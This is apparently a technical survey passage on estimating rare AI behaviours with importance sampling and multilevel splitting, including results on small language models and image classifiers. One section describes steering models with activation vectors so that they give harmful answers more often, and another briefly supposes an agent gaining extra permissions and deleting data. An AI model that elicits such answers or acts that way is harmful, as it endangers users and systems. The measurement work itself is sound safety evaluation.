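The estimate is still unbiased, because rare, absurdly high results bring its long-run average up to the true p. If a draw landed at −5, for example, its weight would be 7 × 10²⁰, and the evaluator would report a probability of 7 × 10¹⁶. Results like this occur less than once in 10²³ repetitions of the whole experiment. In practice every evaluator gets the low figure, which errs in the harmful direction by understating p.

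The proposal now has a divergence of 92 bits from the ideal one, so by Chatterjee and Diaconis's criterion it needs about 6 × 10²⁷ draws. Plain sampling would succeed about once in 3.5 million draws. A bad proposal can therefore need far more draws than plain sampling, even if half its draws succeed.

A small standard error doesn't show that an estimate is sound either, because the evaluator calculates it from the same draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will probably have dropped below that tolerance, whether or not the estimate is accurate. Their bound on that sample size is far too large to matter in practice (over 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), but they also give a practical example, in which they use draws of 100 fair-coin flips to estimate the total probability of all outcomes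 for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The true value is 1. The estimated standard error stays fairly small at every sample size up to a million, so it falsely indicates convergence where the actual error is still large.

### Effective sample size

The usual check on the weights is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

n_eff equals n when all n weights are equal, and it is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest combined, because the estimate then depends almost entirely on a single draw.

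The check can catch a bad proposal. Owen estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks, each taking a random time, lasts more than 70 days. This happened in two of 10,000 plain simulations. Owen then made every task four times as long on average, and n_eff fell to 4.9, with one simulation carrying 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain where any delay holds up the whole project, worked much better. With 200,000 simulations, n_eff was about 7,470 and the estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of about 1%. The plain simulations had overestimated the probability by a factor of about six.

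But n_eff does not reveal the failure in the two-sided normal example. About 5,000 of the 10,000 draws are successes, and their effective sample size is about 1,270. No draw landed below −5, so this figure and any other statistic calculated from the draws would be the same whether or not values below −5 count as successes.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) lists further defects in the formula. It always gives a value between 1 and n, so it can't reveal that the variance is infinite. It also ignores where the draws fall and what the evaluator wants to estimate. Suppose the evaluator returns to the original problem, where only values above 6 count as successes, and applies the formula to all 10,000 draws instead of just the successes. The formula gives an effective sample size of only a handful, although the estimate is accurate to 2.6%, because the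 failures have enormous weights but don't enter the estimate.

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose another check: the average share of the total weight held by the largest weight should be below a threshold such as 1%. They also show how this check can fail. Suppose the proposal picks each of a million boxes equally often, but the target distribution puts half its probability on one box and spreads the rest evenly. A sample of 1,000 boxes misses that one box 99.9% of the time. All the weights are then equal, so n_eff is at its maximum of 1,000 and the largest weight has a share of only 0.1%, even though the sample has missed the box with half of the target's probability.

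### Why long texts are difficult

A language model assigns a probability to each token in turn, so the importance weight of a text is the product of one ratio per token, and small differences between the proposal and the baseline compound.

Suppose that at 1,000 points in a text, the baseline uses each of two synonyms half the time, while the proposal uses one of them 60% of the time, and that these choices don't affect success. Each choice adds 0.029 bits of divergence, but together they add 29.4 bits, so the evaluator needs about 700 million times as many draws. With 100 such choices, the factor would be about eight. A proposal for long texts should therefore change only the choices that affect success.

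Angell and colleagues keep their proposals close to the target model in two ways. The altered model writes only the opening of an answer and the target model writes the rest, so every token after the opening has a ratio of exactly 1. The researchers also mix the two models' probabilities at each token. If the target model's share of the mixture is α, no token can have a ratio above 1/α. These limits multiply across tokens, so the guarantee is weak for a whole text. With α at 0.1, the limit for 100 tokens is 10¹⁰⁰.

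Agents' transcripts also contain replies from tools, such as the output of a program. If the tools behave identically for both models, the probabilities of their replies appear in both P(x) and Q(x) and cancel. The evaluator then needs the two models' probabilities only for the tokens the agent wrote.

### The AI under test as the proposal

When an evaluator compares a new model with an older one, the new model is an obvious proposal distribution because it succeeds often. The evaluator runs it repeatedly and weights each successful transcript by its probability under the older model divided by its probability under the new one. The evaluator then averages the weights over all runs, counting failures as zero.

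Importance sampling can also fail because the two models succeed in different ways. Suppose the older model has a 2⁻²⁰ chance of solving a problem by searching through cases and a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of solving it by a short, elegant argument. The new model nearly always finds the elegant argument and searches through cases only once in a billion runs. Even if the weights for the elegant argument are well behaved, a thousand runs will give an estimate of about 40 bits, when the true figure is 20. Yang and colleagues warn about proposals that succeed in ways unnatural for the baseline, since these rarely sample the ways it would actually succeed. The error overstates the new model's achievement, and it can be largest when the new model's methods are most original.

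The older model with a hint added to its prompt may be a safer proposal. It succeeds more often than it would without the hint, and its successes are more likely to resemble the ones it would produce without the hint. The weight is the transcript's probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. But a hint that points to the elegant argument would cause the same problem again.

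### An upper bound on the bits

The new model's successes can also provide a bound that remains valid when they miss some of the older model's routes. Let R be any distribution that produces only successes. Since P(x) = p · P*(x) for every success,

D(R‖P) = log₂(1/p) + D(R‖P*)

A divergence is never negative, so

bits beyond baseline ≤ D(R‖P)

with equality only when R is the ideal proposal. Yang and colleagues give a more general version of this identity, which also covers distributions that sometimes fail.

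If R is the new model conditioned on success, then R(x) = Q(x)/r for each successful transcript x, where r is the new model's success rate. The bound is the average of log₂[Q(x)/P(x)] over the new model's successes, plus log₂(1/r). Suppose the new model succeeds half the time, and its successful transcripts average 400 bits of improbability under the new model and 430 under the old one. The upper bound on the achievement is then 430 − 400 + 1 = 31 bits.

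In the normal example, the successes from the proposal centred at 6 give an upper bound of 33.9 bits. This bound holds whether the true figure is 29.9 or 21.7 bits. The same draws gave a wrong estimate when the evaluator used them for importance sampling.

The bound is also easier to estimate than p because it averages logarithms, so a single rare draw is less likely to dominate the result. In a small example from Yang and colleagues, batches of draws usually gave estimates close to the true value for a divergence of this kind, but severely underestimated χ².

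An upper bound on the bits is a lower bound on p. It can stop a developer from exaggerating an achievement, and it can establish that a dangerous behaviour has at least a certain probability, but it can't show that a behaviour is rare.

For long transcripts the bound is usually very loose. The excess, D(R‖P*), includes every difference in wording, layout and order between the new model's successes and the older model's. If these differences average 0.05 bits per token, they add 500 bits over a transcript of 10,000 tokens. The bound will then exceed 500 bits even if the older model solves the problem half the time and the achievement is therefore worth one bit. In the extreme case R is a single written solution, and the bound is the improbability of that exact text. The exact text of the page about vaccines scored 3,000 bits against a language model, while producing any acceptable page scored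 2.

Comparing only the final answers would remove the differences in wording, but it requires the older model's probability of giving each answer. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of every line of reasoning that leads to the answer, and it is usually as hard to calculate as p.

### Mixing in the baseline

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommends including the baseline itself in the proposal. With probability α the evaluator draws from the baseline, and otherwise from the special proposal. The weight is then

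P(x) / [αP(x) + (1 − α)Q(x)] ≤ 1/α

Here the evaluator makes the choice once per transcript, so the limit applies to the whole transcript, however long it is. At worst, the estimate is roughly as accurate as plain sampling with αn draws. Owen mentions 1/10 and 1/2 as possible values of α, and notes that mixing can make the estimate less accurate if the special proposal is already very good.

Mixing limits the error from a missed region, but the draws may still miss it. In the two-sided normal example with α at 0.1, about 1,000 of the 10,000 draws come from the baseline, and the chance that any of them falls below −5 is 0.03%, so the evaluator will almost certainly report about 30 bits. If one falls there, its weight is 10 and the estimate jumps to about one in 1,000, or 10 bits, rather than to a probability above 1.

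An evaluator who knows about the second region can get a much better estimate by drawing half the sample from a bell curve centred at 6 and half from one centred at −5. This gives 21.7 bits with a relative error of 3.5%. Owen describes the same approach for power grids, with components for about 5,000 ways a grid can fail, but adds that such a mixture covers only the failures somebody has thought of.

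### Fitting a proposal with the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches a family of proposals for the Q with the smallest D(P*‖Q), which is the Q that gives the baseline's successes the highest average log-probability. The evaluator estimates that average from weighted draws, fits a new proposal, draws from it and repeats.

The search needs some successes to start from, and an unaltered baseline may not produce any. Owen describes the standard remedy, which is to lower the threshold for success to a high quantile of the current scores. In the one-sided normal example, if the threshold in each round is the value that 10% of draws exceed, and the fit changes only the centre of the bell curve, the threshold rises from about 1.3 to 3.0 and then 4.6, and reaches 6 in the fourth round. This method requires scores that distinguish near misses from distant failures, which pass/fail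 scores don't do.

A more flexible family can reduce the divergence but risks infinite variance. If the fit can also change the width of the bell curve, the best choice for values above 6 is a narrow curve centred at 6.16. The remaining divergence falls from 2.6 bits to about 0.6, and Beh and colleagues show that it stays near that level however high the threshold goes. But the narrow curve falls off faster than the baseline, so weights far from its centre grow without limit and the variance is infinite. According to *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), the typical error can still be moderate in such cases. However, Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain sampling may converge faster once both methods have enough draws to work.

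The method can also settle on one region and miss another. Owen tested it on two independent standard normal values, using ten rounds of 1,000 draws. For the probability that both values exceed 6, the search moved towards the right region and gave a satisfactory estimate. For the probability that at least one value exceeds 6, there were two equally likely regions. The search moved towards only one, so the estimate was about half the true probability. The error was only one bit because the example was symmetrical. If the missed region had been a thousand times more likely than the other, the error would have been about ten bits.

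Every version of importance sampling also needs the proposal to produce at least one real success. Wu and Hilton point out that this makes estimating the probability at least as hard as finding an example of the behaviour. If the proposal produces no successes, the estimate is zero, as it would be with plain sampling.

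## Importance sampling tested on language models

To test importance sampling on a language model, researchers need an event whose true probability they know but which is too rare for plain sampling to measure on the same budget. Few events meet both conditions, so the tests so far have used small models, short texts or events that are only moderately rare.

### Rare outputs from random prompts

Wu and Hilton used three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability that a particular target token would be the model's most likely next token after a random prompt. Each prompt had 21 to 34 tokens, most of them drawn independently at random. They generated eight kinds of prompt, including strings of hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code, English words, and a pattern that paired letters with words. They developed their methods on four kinds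 and kept the other four for a final test, which gave similar results.

To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each recipe. They then selected up to 256 targets per recipe with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A target with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² prompts, so its measured probability has a relative error of about 50%. Each estimation method could use roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many plain samples, even the most common targets would appear less than once on average.

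The first proposal changes the probability of each token in the prompt separately. The model gives every possible next token a numerical score, called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest one. The gradient of the target token's logit estimates how much each choice of prompt token would raise that logit. If s is the average gain from a choice, the proposal multiplies that token's baseline probability by e^(s/T), where the constant T controls how strongly the proposal departs from the baseline. The gains depend on the rest of the prompt, so the method draws 256 batches of 256 prompts and updates the average gains after each batch.

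The second proposal scores the whole prompt by multiplying its baseline probability by e^(L/T), where L is the target's logit after that prompt. Nobody can sample directly from the distribution these scores define, so Wu and Hilton used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk from one prompt to the next. At each step, the algorithm picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change so that, in the long run, the walk visits prompts in proportion to their scores. They discarded the first third of the walk because it still depends on the starting point.

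The table gives each method's typical error in bits, calculated from the average squared log errors that Wu and Hilton report. The "best constant" column gives the error from assigning every target the same well-chosen probability, which is about the best that plain sampling can do on this budget.

| Layers in the model | Best constant | Separate tokens | Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
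| 2 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The simpler proposal was better on the one-layer model, the two were almost equal on the two-layer model, and Metropolis–Hastings was better on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton attribute this to interactions between tokens. For example, if the target appears only when the last two tokens of the prompt match, changing either token's probability alone doesn't capture the pattern. They believe larger models have more of these interactions.

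The kind of prompt mattered as much as the size of the model. On the four-layer model, Metropolis–Hastings had an error of 1.5 bits on the letter-and-word pattern, against 3.1 for the simpler proposal. On Spanish text, Metropolis–Hastings did worse, with an error of 3.2 bits against 2.7. An evaluator who didn't know the true probabilities would have had trouble deciding which method to trust.

The errors in the table are also smaller because Wu and Hilton applied a correction that an evaluator usually couldn't. Raw estimates were often zero, so they adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets, which are unavailable for a new kind of event.

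They acknowledge that a single forbidden token is also easy to filter out. They suggest using a second model to define more realistic events, for example by asking it whether the first model's code contains a bug.

### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Angell and colleagues used a second model as the judge in this way. For each prompt, they estimated the elicitation probability of a harmful answer. Their main test gave five open models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark with no jailbreak added.

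Even without importance sampling, drawing many answers to each request turned up harmful ones that a single answer missed. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

To build a proposal distribution, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on a set of safe examples and a set of unsafe ones. The difference between the average activations for the two sets is a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more common.

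A stronger push produces more harmful answers but moves the proposal further from the original model. The researchers therefore had to choose how strongly to push, when the original model takes over, and how large a share it has in the mixture. They tried a grid of combinations on a tenth of the requests, chose one by the cross-entropy method, and used it for every request. For all five models, the chosen combination had the lowest error of those they compared.

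The resulting estimates generally agreed with brute force while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. They also tested two kinds of misbehaviour, flattery and made-up facts, on 20 harmless prompts each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for rarer behaviours.

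The brute-force figures are a weak check when harmful answers are rare, because they come from only 10,000 answers per request. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, a sample of that size contains one harmful answer on average. Finding exactly one is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any probability from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, a range of almost eight bits.

The comparison also leaves out every request for which brute force found no harmful answer, about 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. These requests include most of the rarest events. A request whose true probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁵ is included only if brute force happens to find one, and its reference value is then at least ten times too high.

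Some of the estimates are far too low to check with 10,000 answers. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹², or about 38 bits. The researchers had another model paraphrase the requests, and the estimate for one paraphrase of this request was 1.5 × 10⁻³, or about 9 bits. Plain sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates drew harmful answers quickly, but it can't confirm the 38-bit figure. The probability may be that low, or the steered model may have missed a more likely way for Phi-4 to give a harmful answer.

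The judge's errors matter more as the event gets rarer. Suppose the judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful. Brute force and importance sampling could then both estimate the probability of a harmful answer at 10⁻⁴ for a model that never gives one.

### Training the proposal

Yang and colleagues build a proposal by changing the model's weights, using a method they call iterative unalignment. The method needs a surrogate, which is a quantity that has a gradient and tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, but it doesn't need examples of the event. If the event is that a certain token appears somewhere in a text, the surrogate is the token's log-probability, averaged over all positions.

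Each training step draws 128 texts from the current proposal, then adjusts the weights to raise the surrogate minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, summed over the text. If the penalty is too weak, the proposal concentrates on a few successful texts and the estimate comes out too low. If it is too strong, successes remain rare. The method therefore strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size is below a target and relaxes it when the size is above. Training stops after 300 steps, and the evaluator then draws fresh texts for the estimate.

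The researchers tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion. Most events were one token appearing in a text of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Others required three tokens together or a high score from a simple profanity detector.

For the single-token events, they could estimate the true probability p very precisely without waiting for the event to happen. In each ordinary text, they added up the model's probability of producing the token at every position until it appeared. Because a token can first appear only once in a text, the expected value of this sum is exactly p. Every text contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears in it. With 1,024,000 texts, the relative error was 1.3% for an event with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. Plain counting would need about 100 billion texts to get within 10%.

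Yang and colleagues then compared their method with plain sampling. The table shows how many ten-token texts from GPT-2 Small each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. The last column also accounts for training the proposal.

| Event | Probability | Texts, plain sampling | Texts, trained proposal | Plain sampling's cost relative to the trained proposal's |
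|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three common words in order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
| Three words in order, one of them rare | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| The same three words in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| One token (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |

Training the proposal takes the same amount of computing however common the event is, so it saves computing overall only when the event is rare. For single-token events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average saving was more than 800-fold at every text length and accuracy level the researchers plotted. With 50-token texts, the trained proposal took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor, while plain sampling would have taken about 25 days.

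The estimates are still rough. With 128 texts per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude over 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. That is a factor of 15, or 3.9 bits. An error of this size would be far too large for a precise comparison of two models, but it is small enough to distinguish a 20-bit event from a 30-bit one.

Gemma-2 needed about four times as many texts as GPT-2 Small for the same accuracy on single-token events. Allowing three words in any order made estimation harder than fixing the order, because the proposal had to cover six orders instead of one. For one token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, which is the harmful direction of error.

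These events also have an unusually good surrogate, since a token's log-probability is closely related to whether the token appears. To test a poorer match, the researchers trained a proposal to produce the word "connect" and used it for other events. The error grew both when other words also counted as successes and when the text had to contain additional words.

A surrogate that is too broad wastes samples on failures but doesn't distort the estimate, while one that is too narrow can miss successes that account for much of the event's probability. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest aiming the surrogate at a necessary condition for the event. For example, if the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and deletes data, the surrogate could reward any attempt to issue the delete command, including attempts that fail for lack of permission.

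### Rewriting texts with a Markov chain

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) avoid training a proposal. They start with one text, cut it at a random point and have the model write a new ending. They then keep either the new or the old version, using a rule that favours higher scores. Repeating this gives a Markov chain, a sequence in which each text depends only on the one before it. They run chains with different strengths of preference for high scores and combine the results, correcting for the preference. Because the original model writes every ending, its probabilities cancel out of the weights, and the method needs only the texts and their scores.

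The test used a small model trained to write children's stories. One score was a readability index, which estimates the age a reader needs to be from the lengths of words and sentences, so a very high score is a failure for this model. The baseline was 4.2 million texts of 100 tokens each, sampled from the model in the ordinary way. With about the same number of tokens, the chains reached scores that never occurred in the ordinary sample, and they could be used to estimate probability densities orders of magnitude lower than the ordinary sample could.

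Many of the texts with the highest reading ages in the chains repeated one syllable dozens of times, as in a character named "Trurururu". The model gave these texts a high probability, although no person would write them. An evaluator trying to guess the failures in advance would probably have looked for long words and complicated sentences instead.

The estimates in the far tail have no independent check. Dorman and colleagues compared their results with those from chains half as long, and for some tail estimates the difference was almost as large as the estimate itself. They conclude that the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

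Yang and colleagues tried this method on five of their single-token events, using 1.38 times the total computation their own method needed. The chains gave an estimate of 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ for an event with a true probability of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, and 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ for one with a true probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. They produced no successes for the three rarer events, whose probabilities ranged from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. The trained proposals produced successes for all five events, and every estimate was within a factor of two of the true probability.

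The comparison may be unfair to the chains, because Yang and colleagues used the same preference strengths for every event and didn't tune them. Even for the most common event, the chains produced the token only 1.7 times as often as the original model, while the trained proposal produced it in 62% of texts, so the preference was evidently too weak. With stronger settings, the chains might have found the rarer tokens, although Yang and colleagues argue that rewriting the end of a text is a poor way to reach isolated successes. They also warn that chains can pass the usual convergence test without finding the event.

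### Drawing a trained network at random

The number of bits can be much larger when the baseline draws the weights of a whole network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the probability that randomly drawn weights would fall close to a trained network's weights, in the region where the network behaves almost the same. If each of a million weights independently had a one-in-two chance of being acceptable, the probability would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or a million bits, and ordinary sampling would in practice never find such a network.

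Scherlis and Belrose's method moves away from the trained weights in random directions, measures how far it can go before the behaviour changes too much, and converts these distances into a volume. A few long directions can account for nearly all of that volume. With a million weights and a uniform baseline, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much volume. A random sample will usually miss the longest directions, so the estimated volume is too small and the number of bits too large. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error with importance sampling, which favours longer directions by using gradient information that common training algorithms already collect.

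They found that the number of bits rises as a language model trains and is higher for networks that fit their training data but do badly on new data. They interpret it as a measure of the network's complexity. Because it covers only one region of parameter space, it differs from the number of bits for achieving equally good performance. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives an identical network at a different point, and entirely different networks may perform just as well. Counting all of these would raise the probability and lower the number of bits.

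### Long runs, hidden likelihoods and missing signals

The longest texts in Yang and colleagues' tests had 50 tokens, while an agent may write tens of thousands. For single-token events of similar rarity on GPT-2 Small, their method needed 349 texts when each was 10 tokens long, 255 at 30 tokens and 1,103 at 50. These figures don't show how the number needed would grow over a long run.

Angell and colleagues give formulas for models that reason before answering and for conversations with several turns, but lacked the computing power to test them. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include every token of the reasoning, even if the judge reads only the final answer. For a conversation, the evaluator also needs a model of how the user would reply.

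Most of these methods require likelihoods, which many commercial models don't provide. Dorman and colleagues point out that their method can work through an ordinary interface, provided the evaluator can cut an answer short and have the model continue from there. They tested it only on small open models.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used only prompts and answers to estimate how likely two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were to give an excessively long answer. They used splitting instead of importance sampling. They generated artificial prompts by converting random numbers into tokens, so they present the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

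The hardest events to estimate are those that provide neither examples nor a useful gradient. Angell and colleagues need unsafe examples to calculate the steering vector and some harmful answers to choose its settings. Yang and colleagues can do without examples if they have a surrogate. It is unclear what the surrogate would be for an agent that must find and exploit a server flaw nobody knows about yet.

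None of these studies estimated the probability that an older model would match a newer one's achievement. If the achievement is a proof, a surrogate that rewards the older model for writing something similar to the newer model's solution could miss a different proof that the older model was more likely to find.

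## Splitting a rare success into likelier steps

Splitting estimates a small probability without a proposal distribution. The evaluator draws every step from the baseline but copies the runs that get closer to success than most. If success takes nine stages, and a tenth of the runs that start each stage complete it, the probability of success is one in a billion.

Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described splitting in a 1951 paper on particle transmission, the problem of how often particles get through a barrier. A thick shield may stop all but one neutron in a billion, so in a simulation that follows neutrons one at a time, almost none get through. With splitting, the simulation replaces a neutron that reaches a chosen depth in the shield with several copies, each with a share of the original's weight, and follows each copy separately. Someone has to choose these depths, but in 2007 Frédéric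 Cérou and Arnaud Guyader published adaptive multilevel splitting, which sets the levels automatically from the runs' scores. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats it as the same method as subset simulation, which engineers use to study structural failures.

### The product formula

Let s be the score of a run and L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K a series of thresholds, where L_K is the score of the achievement. A run that reaches the last threshold has also reached all the lower ones, so

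p = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1})

The formula is exact and does not assume that the stages are independent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the bits for the separate stages add up to the bits beyond baseline.

Ordinary sampling is enough to estimate the first factor if L₁ is low. Estimating the second factor requires baseline draws that have already passed L₁, which the first stage provides. Each stage leaves fewer draws, so the evaluator has to build their number up again.

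### One adaptive round

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, apply adaptive splitting to the inputs of a neural network, such as slightly altered images. With 1,000 inputs and thresholds at the median, one round goes as follows:

1. The evaluator scores all 1,000 inputs.
2. The median score becomes the next threshold, unless it is already past the target, in which case the target becomes the threshold.
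3. The evaluator records the fraction of inputs at or above the threshold, which estimates one factor of the product, and discards the others.
4. The evaluator draws from the survivors at random, with repeats, until there are 1,000 inputs again.
5. A Markov chain makes a series of small random changes to each copy. It rejects any change that takes the score below the threshold, and accepts or rejects the rest by a rule that preserves the baseline's proportions among the inputs above it.

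The rounds continue until the threshold reaches the target, and the estimate of p is the product of the recorded fractions. The fifth step, called rejuvenation, keeps the population from filling up with identical copies of a few lucky inputs.

Text and agents' runs unfold over time, which allows a simpler version of this step. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, score each run by the highest level it reaches. To replace a discarded run, they copy a better one up to the moment it passes the threshold, then use the baseline to simulate a new ending, so no Markov chain is necessary.

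### The error over thirty levels

Suppose an achievement lies 30 bits beyond the baseline, and the evaluator splits it into thirty steps, each with a probability of one half, using 1,000 runs per step. By the formula for plain sampling, the squared relative error of each step's estimated probability is (1 − 0.5)/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.001. If the errors are independent, the thirty squared errors add up to 0.03, so the relative error of the product is √0.03, which is about 17%, or a quarter of a bit.

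This takes at most 30,000 runs, while plain sampling would need about 36 billion for the same accuracy. The difference grows with rarity, because each further bit adds one level of 1,000 runs to this method but doubles the number of runs plain sampling needs. A 60-bit event would take 60,000 runs and have a relative error of about 24%. Step size matters little. Nine steps of one in ten, with the same total number of runs, would give an error of about 16%.

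These figures assume that the runs at each level are independent draws from the baseline above the threshold. In practice, the runs descend from a few survivors. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* noted that there were very few theoretical results outside this ideal case.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because they don't cancel. If the true probability of passing each level is 0.5 but we measure it as 0.45, each level adds 0.15 bits too many to the estimate, and thirty levels add about 4.6. The estimate of p is then about 24 times too low. If the errors at each level were also about 10% but random, they would mostly cancel, leaving a total error of about 0.8 bits. More runs per level would shrink the random error but not necessarily the systematic one.

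### What biases the estimate

The most likely source of systematic error is poor rejuvenation. If the Markov chain takes too few steps, the copies stay close to their parents and no longer represent everything the baseline produces above the threshold. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) studies the case without this problem. According to Webb and colleagues, it shows that the estimate is unbiased if the sampling at every level is perfect and the scores have a continuous distribution.

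Webb and colleagues measured the bias by comparing their estimates with those from plain sampling. Keeping the top half of the inputs at each round gave more bias than keeping the top tenth, and the bias was greater for rarer events. One would expect this if errors compound, since keeping half takes more than three times as many rounds as keeping a tenth to reach the same probability. Longer chains improved the estimates when half the inputs were kept, but chain length made little difference in their first set of tests when a tenth were kept.

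Tied scores can also cause bias. Suppose a program sets its threshold to keep a tenth of the samples, but 30% of them score at or above it because many have the same score. If the program still records one tenth, its estimate of p will be a third of what it should be, an error of 1.6 bits from a single level. Counting the samples that actually pass, as Webb and colleagues do, avoids this error. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that their program, which scores answers by length or repetitiveness, doesn't allow for ties.

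The estimate can be exactly unbiased when the endings are rerun. Bréhier and colleagues prove this for any intermediate score and any number of runs, even though the evaluator uses the same runs to set the thresholds and estimate the fractions. The program must handle ties correctly and allow for extinction, which happens when no run gets past the next threshold, leaving nothing to copy. Recording zero in that case keeps the average correct, but starting again until some runs reach the target and reporting only that attempt overestimates p.

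### What makes an unbiased estimate unreliable

A poor intermediate score doesn't bias the estimate when the endings are rerun, but it can make almost every individual estimate wrong. Suppose an agent has two approaches to a problem. In 99% of runs it chooses a popular approach that earns partial credit quickly but succeeds once in a billion attempts. In the other 1% it chooses an obscure approach that earns no credit until the end and succeeds once in 1,000. The true probability of success is about one in 100,000, or 16.6 bits.

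An evaluator who starts with 1,000 runs and scores them by partial credit will discard the runs that tried the obscure approach and failed. Nearly all the later copies then descend from runs that used the popular approach, and the estimate is about 30 bits. In about one repetition in 100, one of the original runs succeeds by the obscure approach, so the evaluator keeps it and estimates a probability of about one in 1,000, or 10 bits. The estimated probability is correct when averaged over many repetitions, but 99 evaluators in 100 will report about 13 bits too many, with a small standard error.

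Specialists call this apparent bias. Bréhier and colleagues found cases where different intermediate scores gave confidence intervals that didn't overlap, because there were too few repetitions. Their check for this problem is to run the method with several intermediate scores and look for disagreement, since the estimate has the same expected value under all of them. The check works only if at least one score favours the approach that the others miss.

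Copies that stay too alike also make the result less reliable. If 1,000 runs descend from two ancestors, each run repeats whatever its ancestor did before the last copying, and together they may carry little more information than two runs. Rerunning the endings restores variety only after the point of copying. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* found a related problem when using such populations to solve mathematics questions, where a low effective sample size strongly predicted failure.

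Splitting gives no advantage when success has no detectable intermediate steps. A random guess at a six-digit combination has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. If the lock clicks after each correct digit, the evaluator can copy the runs that have produced a click, and the problem becomes six steps with a one-in-ten chance each. If the lock doesn't click until all six digits are right, no unfinished run looks better than another. Splitting then works no better than plain sampling, and its estimate will almost always be zero.

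Evaluators score many events of interest only as pass or fail, with no intermediate score to measure progress. The ideal intermediate score would be the probability that a run will eventually succeed, given what has happened so far. But as Yang and colleagues point out, this probability at the start of the run is p, the quantity being estimated, so calculating the ideal score includes solving the original problem. One could train a model to predict the score, but ordinary runs succeed only about once in every 1/p attempts, which leaves few successes to learn from. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating how often jailbreaks succeed, is designed to learn a score from data because no natural one exists.

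### Image classifiers and very long answers

Splitting works well for image classifiers because their outputs show how close they are to an error. A classifier gives each possible label a number and chooses the label with the highest number. Webb and colleagues score an altered image by subtracting the correct label's number from the highest number among the other labels. The score is negative while the classifier is right, rises as the gap narrows, and reaches zero at the point of error.

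Their most demanding comparison used a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had already identified the 172 of 500 safety properties that the network could violate. Splitting found a violation of every one, using 10,000 inputs per level, while plain sampling with 10 billion inputs missed the eight rarest. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with plain sampling.

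For the 328 properties that the network could not violate, the true probability of a violation was zero, so the thresholds would have kept rising without ever reaching the target. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen floor and report zero. A reported zero does not prove that violations are impossible, because the sampler may have missed them.

They also tested larger image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters. The estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever plain sampling could produce one. Images with more pixels needed longer Markov chains.

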